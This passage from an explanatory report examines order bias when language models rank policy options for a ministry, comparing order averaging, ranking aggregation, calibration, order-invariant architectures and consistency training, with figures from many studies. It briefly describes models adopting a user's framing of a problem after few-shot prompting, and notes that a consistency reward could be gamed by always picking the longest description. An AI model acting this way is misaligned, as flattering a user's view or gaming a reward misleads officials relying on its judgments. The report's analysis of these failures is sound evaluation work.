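The model's preference and the effect of first place on each policy make three unknowns, but there are only two measurements. If the model has no preference, but first place adds 2.0 to X's log-odds and 1.0 to Y's, the measured log-odds for X are 2.0 and −1.0, the same as in the earlier example. Asking thousands more times would measure these two numbers more precisely without showing which explanation is right. The average can even point to the wrong policy. If the model slightly prefers X, by 0.2, and first place adds 1.0 to X's log-odds and 2.0 to Y's, the average is −0.3, which favors Y.

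The effect of first place does vary. Yin and colleagues found that models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. This variation is harmless if the effect is the same for both options in a pair, because the ministry can calculate a separate $b$ for each pair. But Yin and colleagues paired options of similar quality, so their results don't show what happens when a policy that gains from first place is compared with one that doesn't.

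*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats its single estimate of position bias, $b$, as an average over the choices tested, and finds that the bias affects behaviour mainly when two options are close in value. A published value of $b$ may therefore be a poor guide to the bias for any particular pair of policies.

Averaging over orders also does not remove bias tied to the option itself. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this for features such as length. If a model prefers wordy descriptions, raising the assumed merit of every wordy option and lowering the assumed bias by the same amount predicts exactly the same choices. In 48 sets of real judgments, the data contained no information about how much of the preference was merit and how much was bias, even with up to 26 times as many comparisons.

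In the main test, models had to find the five fully correct answers among 30, some of which contained empty but authoritative-sounding phrases. Voting over both orders found 61% of the correct ones, no more than a plain count of wins. A correction for length found 85%. That correction assumes that longer answers are no better. On a set of news summaries where longer ones tended to be better, it reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

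Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that presenting the same content in a short and a long version separates the two. The ministry could write two such descriptions of each measure to see how much the extra words affect the model's ranking.

### Choosing a set of orders

With more than two measures, the ministry must choose which orders to use. *Cyclic shifts* repeatedly move the top item to the bottom until the original order returns. Adding the reverse of each shift doubles the number of orders. A *Williams square* is a set of orders that statisticians developed for trials in which each patient receives several treatments in turn and one treatment might affect the response to the next.

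| Set of orders | Four options | Six options | Every option equally often in every place | Every pair equally often in either order | Every option equally often directly below every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | 720 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclic shifts | 4 | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Shifts and their reversals | 8 | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Williams square | 4 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
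| Random sample | Any number | Any number | On average | On average | On average |

Cyclic shifts put each measure in every position once, but they preserve most of the original sequence. In the four shifts of the ministry's list, incident reporting comes directly below the licence three times.

Using only the four shifts can produce the wrong winner. Suppose the licence has an underlying score of 1.00 and reporting 0.95, with the other two measures far behind, and each step down the list adds 0.1. Reporting wins whenever it comes directly below the licence, because the extra 0.1 outweighs its deficit of 0.05. It therefore wins three of the four shifts, despite its lower underlying score. With all 24 orders, the four shifts plus their reversals, or a Williams square, the two measures win equally often, which hides the licence's small lead but doesn't reverse it.

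For an even number of options, a Williams square costs no more than cyclic shifts. One for the ministry's measures looks like this:

| Version | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licence | Reporting | Voluntary standards | Liability |
| 2 | Reporting | Liability | Licence | Voluntary standards |
| 3 | Liability | Voluntary standards | Reporting | Licence |
| 4 | Voluntary standards | Licence | Liability | Reporting |

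An odd number of options needs twice as many orders as options, so five measures need ten. The design balances only how often each measure appears in each place and how often it directly follows each of the others. If the model responds differently when the licence is at the top and liability at the bottom, only the full set of orders balances that too. Four measures have 24 possible orders, which is few enough that the ministry may as well use them all for a single important decision.

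Random orders are simple to generate and work for lists of any length, but small samples can be lopsided. With four random orders of four measures, there is a 32% chance that a given measure never comes first. With ten orders, the chance is 6%.

If the list's letters stay in place while the measures move, each measure also gets every letter equally often, so averaging balances label bias too.

### What the average hides when only the winner counts

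Suppose the model values the licence at 1.0, reporting at 0.8, liability at 0.5 and voluntary standards at 0. It adds 0.4 to whichever measure is listed first and always picks the highest total. The licence wins by 1.4 to 0.8 when it is first, but loses to reporting by 1.2 to 1.0 when reporting is first. Liability totals only 0.9 when listed first and voluntary standards only 0.4, so the licence wins both times with 1.0. Over the four cyclic shifts, the licence wins three times and reporting once.

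The average picks the right winner, but the shares of 75% and 25% say little about how strongly the model prefers it. With the same four values, the number of wins depends on the size of the bonus:

| Bonus for first place | Licence | Reporting | Liability | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

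In the last row, the model's value for the licence is still twice its value for liability, but the average shows no preference. Since only first place matters in this example, any balanced set of orders gives the same proportions. With four random orders the proportions can differ, and there is a 26% chance that reporting comes first at least twice, which would be enough for it to draw with the licence or beat it.

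### Combining full rankings

Asking for a full ranking recovers some of the lost information. With the bonus of 0.4, two of the shifts produce the ranking licence, reporting, liability, voluntary standards. In the other two, reporting moves to first when it is listed first, and liability moves to second, ahead of reporting, when it is listed first. The *mean rank* is therefore 1.25 for the licence, 2.0 for reporting, 2.75 for liability and 4.0 for voluntary standards. The winners alone could not separate liability from voluntary standards, because neither ever won.

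*Kemeny's rule* instead looks for the ranking that disagrees least with all the others. If $\hat\sigma_1,\dots,\hat\sigma_m$ are the rankings from the different orders, and $D$ counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders, it chooses

$$\bar\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D(\hat\sigma_i,\sigma).$$

Here both methods give the same order, but they can differ. If three of five prompts produced the ranking licence, reporting, liability, voluntary standards, and the other two put the licence last without changing the order of the rest, reporting would have the better mean rank, 1.6 against 2.2. Kemeny's rule would put the licence first, because the licence beats each of the other measures in three of the five rankings.

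Kemeny's rule is probably the safer choice if the model sometimes overlooks a measure and drops it to the bottom, because a fall of three places counts for less than it does in the mean rank. If the low rankings reflect a real objection to the licence, the mean rank is more informative. The ministry can read the two replies to find out which is the case.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, applied Kemeny's rule to rankings from shuffled lists, a method they call *permutation self-consistency*. Each model sorted 20 shuffled versions of a ten-item list, for example putting arithmetic expressions in order of value or words in alphabetical order. On the arithmetic task, combining the rankings raised agreement with the correct order, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. On all three sorting tasks, the combined ranking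 was better than the best of the 20 individual rankings. Five shuffles gave about 67% of the improvement from 20.

There is also a proof that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows. It assumes that every run gets at least one pair of items right and that the remaining errors are random once the list has been shuffled. A preference for long descriptions breaks the second assumption, because it pushes the same measures up in every run. The proof also assumes that a true ranking exists, which is clear for sums but doubtful for policies.

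Finding the best ranking under Kemeny's rule gets harder as lists grow. Four measures have only 24 possible rankings, so a computer can quickly check them all. Ranking 24 projects requires special algorithms, several of which are available as software.

### Estimating preference and order together

If the model compares measures in pairs, the ministry can fit all the answers at once. A *Bradley-Terry model* gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and predicts choices from differences between scores. Cai and colleagues add an order term, so that the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

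$$s_i-s_j+b\ \text{ if } i \text{ comes first},\qquad s_i-s_j-b\ \text{ if } i \text{ comes second}.$$

The ministry can separate preference from order even when no pair appears in both orders. Suppose it compares the licence with reporting, reporting with liability, and liability with the licence, each time listing the first-named measure first. If each log-odds is the difference between the two measures' scores plus a constant order effect $b$, adding the three cancels the scores and leaves $3b$. The ministry can then divide by three and subtract $b$ from each log-odds.

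The method fails for some common designs. If the current policy always comes first and each alternative second, every comparison contains the current policy's score plus $b$, so the two cannot be estimated separately. Adding one comparison in the opposite order would solve this in principle, but a single answer would give a very imprecise estimate.

To test the method, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments of chatbot answers from 21 models, with each pair of answers judged in both orders. For five order-sensitive models, they then unbalanced the data, leaving only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order. Pooling these judgments without regard to order gave markedly worse predictions of human preferences, but predictions with the order term stayed stable.

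Fitting an order term requires the extra assumption that $b$ is the same for every pair. If $b$ varies with the quality of the options, as Yin and colleagues found, a model fitted to one-sided data will get some pairs wrong. A ministry with only six pairs to compare is better off asking about each in both orders. The order term is more useful for a large archive of comparisons collected without balancing the orders.

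### Does averaging improve the answers?

Asking a model ten times can improve the result just by reducing random variation, so a fair test compares ten different orders with ten repeats of the same order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for models that grade stories and summaries by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions. Six open-weight models graded each text ten times, with the scores listed in a fixed order, in random orders, or in five cyclic shifts and their reversals.

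In 8 of 12 combinations of model and data set, grades averaged over balanced orders agreed better with human ratings than grades from the fixed order did. The other four showed no clear difference. The largest gains came mostly in models with a strong position bias. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.08.

Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, with no detectable difference in 10 of the 12 cases. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, and five gave 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave 8% of it, because the repeats were nearly identical at a temperature of zero. A ministry that can run only a few prompts should therefore vary the order instead of repeating it, unless it wants to measure how much of the variation is due to chance.

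The order of the scores also affected which answer won. When models graded four competing answers, switching from the fixed order to the balanced average changed the winner in 15% to 41% of cases. For GPT-OSS-120B, the winner changed in 21% to 38% of cases, even though the model barely favoured any position overall. Some of these changes may be between answers with nearly equal grades.

Averaging can also succeed when position bias is strong. In the tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a $b$ of 1.42, yet simply counting each answer's wins over both orders identified all five correct answers in each of three sets. The correct answers were clearly better than the rest, which is the easiest case for averaging.

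Results are less encouraging for the simplest version, in which the model is asked twice, with the order swapped, and disagreement counts as a tie. Soumik (2026), also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested this on five models using 400 comparisons of chatbot answers that people had already judged. Swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer significant after correction for the study's 20 statistical comparisons. None of the other models showed a significant gain from swapping alone.

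Soumik also found almost no position bias in any of the five models, so swapping the order had little bias to remove. But the test for bias used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, and a model that declares a tie between identical answers may still favour the first of two different ones. Some of Gemini's gain may come from the ties themselves, because the human verdicts also included ties.

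The rule works poorly on tests where one answer is always better. LLMBar, another test set in the study, pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks attractive. The rule keeps the verdict if both orders agree and declares a tie if they disagree. Because a tie counts as wrong, the rule can never score higher on such a test than the first order alone. A ministry may still prefer a tie, because it shows that the model has no stable verdict.

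### When the average comes out even

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, show how much bias averaging can remove. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probability of each answer. With the answers in their original order, the models seemed to differ greatly, mainly because some were much more likely than others to choose the letter A. The researchers then averaged the results over all possible orders, or over a large sample of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models.

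After averaging, the models trained only to predict text chose nearly evenly among the answers to almost every question. Models further trained as assistants varied more from question to question. The even spread made models falsely appear to represent whichever groups of people were most evenly divided. Someone who uses averaged answers to simulate voters could likewise mistake a model with no stable answer for one that resembles an evenly split public.

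An even spread is reasonable for many of these questions, since a language model has no sex or health insurance to report. But the researchers averaged probabilities, which also makes real preferences look weaker. With a $d$ of 1 and a $b$ of 4, a model that would choose an answer 73% of the time without position bias averages 52% across the orders. Averaging the log-odds instead might have distinguished this preference from a true lack of one.

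Yin and colleagues argue that averaging is unreliable. They point out that using one random order only randomises which option benefits from the bias. This is a serious problem for an official who asks once, but it matters less to a researcher who averages over thousands of questions. They also object that a strong position bias can produce an even split whatever the model prefers.

Both points are correct, but they apply only to particular ways of averaging. An even split at a temperature of zero hides a fragile preference but doesn't reverse it. Their own remedy also averages over both orders, but at a temperature of 1. Where token probabilities are available, the log-odds can reveal the preference without any sampling. In the example with log-odds of 2.0 and −1.0, at a temperature of zero the model picks whichever policy comes first, but the average of 0.5 still shows that it prefers X.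 Position bias that differs between the options is a more serious problem, because averaging can then favour the wrong option at any temperature.

Mazeika and colleagues got better predictions by combining both orders, which supports averaging as a summary of many choices. An average reveals less about a single pair of policies, because Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone are not enough to determine how often a model regards two options as equal. If X wins 60% of the time, the model may favour X in 60% of runs and Y in 40%. It may also favour X in 30% of runs and Y in 20%, regard them as equal in the other 50%, and pick X in 60% of those ties.

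### What to report beside the average

Two models can both choose the licence 57% of the time on average but differ in how much order affects them. One might choose it 88% of the time when it is listed first and 27% when it is listed second, while the other chooses it 58% and 56% of the time. The second model has a slight but stable preference, whereas the recommendation an official gets from the first depends mostly on the order of the list. The ministry should therefore report the result for each order, along with the flip rate and how often the option in each position was chosen.

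*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, for example, balances its measurements over answer order and reports the effects of order and labels separately. In an initial screening, listing an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points, and 83% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs. Swapping the letters attached to the verdicts had no effect. The separate figures also showed that order effects were much larger for gpt-5-mini, which an average over models would have hidden.

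The report should also give the set of orders, the number of repeats, the temperature, and the share of ties and unusable answers. It should state whether the average uses winners, probabilities or log-odds, because the same replies can give an even split under one method and a clear preference under another.

Averaging also doesn't produce an explanation for the combined result. If the licence wins in 15 of 24 orders and reporting wins in 9, the ministry has 24 sets of reasons, each written to support the winner of one run. Giving the official only a reply that favours the licence would make the result look more settled than it is. The official should also see the strongest case for reporting and how often each measure won.

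## Corrections through prompts, calibration, architecture and training

Order averaging leaves the model as it is and tries to cancel the effect of order afterwards, at the cost of asking several times. Other corrections act earlier, and they differ in what the user needs to apply them:

| Correction | What it changes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question | Any chatbot |
| Calibration | The probabilities of the answers | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers |
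| Architecture | How the model processes the list | The model's weights and the software that runs it |
| Training | The weights | The weights, training questions and computing power |

A ministry that subscribes to a commercial chatbot can rewrite its prompts and perhaps attempt a rough calibration. Only the developer can change the architecture or training, unless the ministry runs an open-weight model.

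### Rewriting the question

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the order. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly. The imbalance between letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points on one exam and from 3.3 to 3.9 on another. Newer models may follow such an instruction better. The ministry should still tell the model that the order is arbitrary, but shouldn't count on this to remove position bias.

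Removing the option letters worked much better, eliminating most of GPT-3.5's imbalance while barely changing its accuracy. But Zheng, Zhou and colleagues call this impractical, mainly because most of the open models lost accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of whole answers. That objection doesn't apply to an official who reads the model's written reply. The greater risk is that position bias remains or grows, as it did when Brucks and Toubia replaced letters with symbols.

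Asking a model to reason before it chooses can greatly reduce order bias. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. When the model reasoned first, its flip rate fell from 75% to 32% on one test set, but only from 65% to 52% on a harder one. Reasoning can also increase the bias. In a test of grading texts on a scale, described below, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed its answer 9.4 percentage points more often than the ordinary version when the scale was reversed.

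Allowing a tie should help if flips come from indifference, but models may not use the option. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two Gemma 4 models compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. The smaller model declared a tie in 3.6% of pairs and flipped in 29.9%. The larger one declared a tie in 0.4% and flipped in about 10%. Even when the human ratings were close, the models mostly flipped instead of declaring a tie. Mahajan and colleagues, however, found that models often called abstract values equal, so the ministry has to check whether its model uses the tie option.

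Showing the model solved examples reduced flips more than any of these. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma model 680 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions and no clear answer. When they swapped the order of the actions, the model changed its choice in 14.3% of the dilemmas with no examples, 4.3% after four arbitrary examples and 2.1% after four carefully chosen ones. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the temperature was 0.7. But the chosen examples also made the model more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem when people asked for everyday advice, raising the share of such replies from 5% to 29%. An official who describes the licence as "the plan that would strangle start-ups" might then get the same answer in both orders because the model has adopted the official's view.

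### Scoring each policy alone

The ministry can also avoid a list entirely. It describes the licence in one conversation and asks for a score from 0 to 10, does the same for the other three measures, and ranks them by score. No measure comes first, so position bias between the measures is impossible. (The order of the scores or criteria in the instructions can still have an effect.)

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, compared the two approaches. They trained models to judge which of two answers to a question is better, either by comparing them directly or by scoring each alone. A tie in the scores leaves the pair undecided, much as a flip does. On questions with checkable answers, the results were:

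| Model | Pairs that flip when compared | Pairs that tie when scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 44.1% | 25.1% |
| The same model after training | 36.8% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B after training | 21.9% | 13.7% |

Scoring alone left fewer pairs undecided, but it did not make the judgments more accurate. If a coin toss settles each tie, the trained 8B model picks the better answer 58.5% of the time by scoring and 58.8% of the time by direct comparison. For the 70B model, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%.

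The main drawback of scoring options separately is that the scores may not be comparable. If the licence gets 7 and liability gets 6, the model may have judged the licence against an ideal policy and liability against what governments usually achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues found that separate scores lay closer together than side-by-side scores, so small random differences matter more. Averaging the scores from several runs reduced ties and improved accuracy. A shared description of what a 3, a 5 and an 8 mean would probably help too.

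Some policy questions also require comparison. A licence may deserve an 8 when scored alone but add little once the country has strict liability. To find that out, the ministry has to put both policies in the same prompt, where their order can again affect the answer.

### Dividing out the pull of a label

Calibration leaves the prompt alone and corrects the probabilities. PriDe, the method that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that a letter's probability is the product of two things, the model's general pull towards that letter and the merit of the option that carries it:

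$$P(\text{letter } i)\;\propto\;\text{pull}_i\times\text{merit of the option at } i.$$

It first takes a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and asks each in all its cyclic shifts. Every option then carries every letter once. If $P_s(i)$ is the probability of letter $i$ in shift $s$, and there are $n$ shifts, the merits cancel out of the geometric mean and leave the pull:

$$\text{pull}_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\ln P_s(i)\right).$$

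PriDe averages these pulls over the sample. The model then answers each remaining question once, and PriDe divides each letter's probability by that letter's average pull and rescales the results to add up to 1.

An invented sample question with two options shows the arithmetic:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence is A, liability is B | 80% | 20% |
| Liability is A, licence is B | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 67% | 33% |

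The model favors A over B by two to one, which gives bias weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Suppose it answers a new question with 60% for A and 40% for B. Dividing each probability by its weight gives 0.60/0.67 = 0.9 and 0.40/0.33 = 1.2, which rescale to 43% and 57%, so the corrected answer is B. The weights include position bias as well as label bias because the letters stay in place while the options move.

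With a 5% sample and four options, PriDe takes an average of 1.15 prompts per question, compared with four for a full set of shifts. In 2023, it balanced the letters better than reordering did for the same small number of prompts, averaged over 20 models. Pulls estimated on one exam subject also carried over to others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. GPT-3.5 didn't reveal its probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from 100 answers per prompt. A ministry with a single important decision gains nothing from PriDe, because it can ask that question in every order.

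### Why the 2026 results look worse

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested calibration on tasks with an ordered scale, such as grading film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant very positive, and relabelled the solved examples in the prompt to match. The reversal still changed grades in ten recent commercial models, from 8.5% of grades for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. At a temperature of 0.7, six of the ten models changed significantly more grades after the reversal than when the same prompt was repeated.

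The researchers then tried two corrections on Qwen3-8B across five data sets. PriDe raised accuracy by 0.9 points but also raised the flip rate by 0.7. *Contextual calibration*, an older method, estimates the model's bias from a prompt with an empty or meaningless input in place of the text. It lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the flip rate by 3.3. Changing the task affected the flip rate far more. Using three grades instead of five lowered it by 16 points, and leaving out the explanation of the scale raised it by 49.

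These results don't contradict those of 2023, which measured the lean towards particular letters instead of the flip rate. Ok and colleagues compared the two kinds of correction on 41 open models and 12 sets of questions. Corrections like PriDe, and averaging each order with its reverse, both roughly halved the variation in accuracy between letters. Averaging also removed about a third of the flips, while the PriDe-type corrections removed almost none. (Some of the answers that averaging stabilised were stably wrong.)

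PriDe can miss a bias that varies between questions, because it divides the answer probabilities for every question by the same estimate of the model's pull toward each label. If a model is drawn to A on half the questions and equally strongly to B on the rest, the average pull is even, so PriDe changes nothing and every flip caused by reordering the options remains. Yin and colleagues found that the bias reversed in this way between good and poor options. A rating scale adds another difficulty, because a model may associate 5 with praise whatever the prompt says, and that pull depends on the text.

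PriDe should therefore work best when a model leans strongly the same way on nearly every question. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues retested it on pairs of chatbot answers. On one set, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate from 75% to 54% and Qwen3-32B's from 17% to 14%, but on another, Llama's flip rate rose from 65% to 84%.

Neither method suits open-ended recommendations, which have no fixed set of option letters to correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied contextual calibration to free text in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, and the model produced nonsense.

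### Removing order from the model's calculations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead changed how an existing model processes the list, without retraining the model. Their method, PINE, modifies the causal mask and the position encoding, the two parts of a transformer that depend on order.

First, it lets the options attend to one another in both directions, so the model can use the descriptions of the other three measures when it processes the licence, wherever the licence appears in the list. The words within each description still run from left to right, since scrambling them would destroy the meaning.

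PINE also has to give the options positions that don't depend on the order of the list. With the position encoding switched off, it measures how strongly each option attends to each of the others, averaging over the length of the text so that long descriptions gain no advantage. When the model processes the licence, PINE places the licence last and the other options before it, with the most relevant one closest. It does the same for every other option and for each word of the answer, in every layer. None of these steps uses the original order, so the output is provably the same for all 24 orders of the ministry's list.

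The proof covers only the order of the measures. If each measure is labelled with a letter, changing the licence's label from A to B still changes the input and may change the answer.

The researchers tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of 23 data sets in which a model picks the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy for a selection of models, with the answers in random order for the unmodified versions:

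| Model | All questions | With PINE | Reasoning questions | With PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 72.8% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.5% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Qwen 1.5 72B was the only one of nine models to lose accuracy overall with PINE. The large gains on reasoning questions are harder to explain by order alone, because Llama 3 8B scored 73.4% with PINE and only 69.0% with averaging over both orders. Perhaps comparing two chains of reasoning is easier when the model can read each in light of the other. When models had to find an answer in a set of documents, PINE made little difference on average. They gained 1.2 points with 10 documents and lost 2.0 with 20.

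PINE took about twice as long as normal for two answers and eight times as long for 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised the code. For two policies, it therefore takes about as long as asking in both orders. It also requires changing the attention calculation in every layer, so people who use closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it, because they can only send and receive text.

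Later designs build order invariance into the model. *Seeing the Options* (2026) describes *Set-LLM*, which changes the attention mask and position encoding so that the model processes inputs as an unordered set. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* describes Von 1.2, a decision model in which every option starts at the same position and attends only to the question and itself. This removed all flips on its order test.

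Isolating the options in this way has the same weakness as scoring each policy alone, because the model can't take liability into account while it processes the licence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar separation on Llama 3 8B without retraining, and the model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 64.8% to 61.7%. Models trained with the separation may perform better. Von 1.2 also returns only probabilities, so an official would get no reasons to examine.

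An order-invariant model would recommend the licence in all 24 orders even if it rated liability only slightly lower, so reordering the options would no longer show how close the two were. The ministry would have to look at the probabilities, or describe one measure as slightly cheaper and see whether the recommendation changed.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Training can also discourage order effects without a new architecture. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, one good and one deliberately worse. In one version, the model saw each pair in both orders and earned a reward whenever it picked the better answer. In another, it earned the reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders. The table shows the effect on the 8B model:

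| Training | Flip rate, checkable questions | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 36.8% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 28.7% | 26.0% |

The joint reward cut flips by 8.1 points on the first set and by 1.7 points on JudgeBench, where the drop amounts to about six of 350 pairs and could be chance. Accuracy in each order barely changed on the first set. On JudgeBench it fell from 63.1% to 52.3% in one order and rose from 51.4% to 64.6% in the other, so the gap between the orders reversed and stayed about as large. Using a larger model reduced flips more. The 70B judge flipped on only 21.9% and 20.6% of pairs in the two sets without the joint reward.

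Zheng, Yuan and colleagues separated the reward for consistency from the reward for being right. They built on GRPO, a training method that has a model answer a question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Their version pools the answers from all orders into one group, and gives an extra reward to answers that match the most common choice (for pairs, to answers that agree across the two orders). Flip rates for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of paired answers were:

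| Training | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 65.2% | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 19.4% | 43.9% | 14.9% | 23.1% |
| With pooling and the consistency reward | 12.0% | 41.7% | 12.8% | 17.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct answers, and the parts aimed at order bias added 2 to 7 points. On the hard comparisons in JudgeBench, the trained model changed its choice in more than half the pairs when the researchers moved the answers together with their labels.

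### Does this consistency carry over to policy questions?

None of these studies tested a trained model on choices between policies, and the gains may not carry over in full. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates fall steeply as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.95 across models and exams. Training on right answers may therefore reduce flips largely by teaching the model to recognise those answers. The ministry's question has no right answer, so training cannot reduce flips that way. A reward for consistency alone needs no answer key, but a model could earn it by always picking the measure with the longest description.

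De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide the closest evidence, although they did not train on checkable tasks either. They had the smaller Gemma model write arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, compare its own arguments in both orders, and learn from the winners. If its preferred argument changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. On the 680 ambiguous moral dilemmas, which were not in the training data, its flip rate fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. They did not measure how often its answers changed when the order stayed the same, so part of the fall may be due to less random variation.

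The model was more consistent after training, but its judgment did not improve. It identified the moral of a fable correctly 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5% before training, and accepted the user's framing slightly more often. It sided with whichever party told the story about as often as it had before.

The consistency was also limited to one kind of task. When the same trained model judged which of two arguments was better, its flip rate rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. Training can thus make a model more consistent when it gives advice and less consistent when it compares texts, so a developer's figures for one task do not show how the model will perform on the other.

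*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence of transfer between political questions. It trained models to treat opposing political sides alike, and they also did well on a test of even-handedness that was not part of the training. But that test measures how helpful a model is to each side, and a model can be equally helpful to both while still favouring whichever policy is listed first.

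Researchers could test whether consistency training on exams and paired answers carries over to policy rankings by training an open model this way and measuring its flip rate on pairs of policies before and after. They would also need to repeat each pair in the same order, because training that makes a model more decisive also reduces its random variation, and a lower flip rate alone could not show whether position bias or random variation had fallen.
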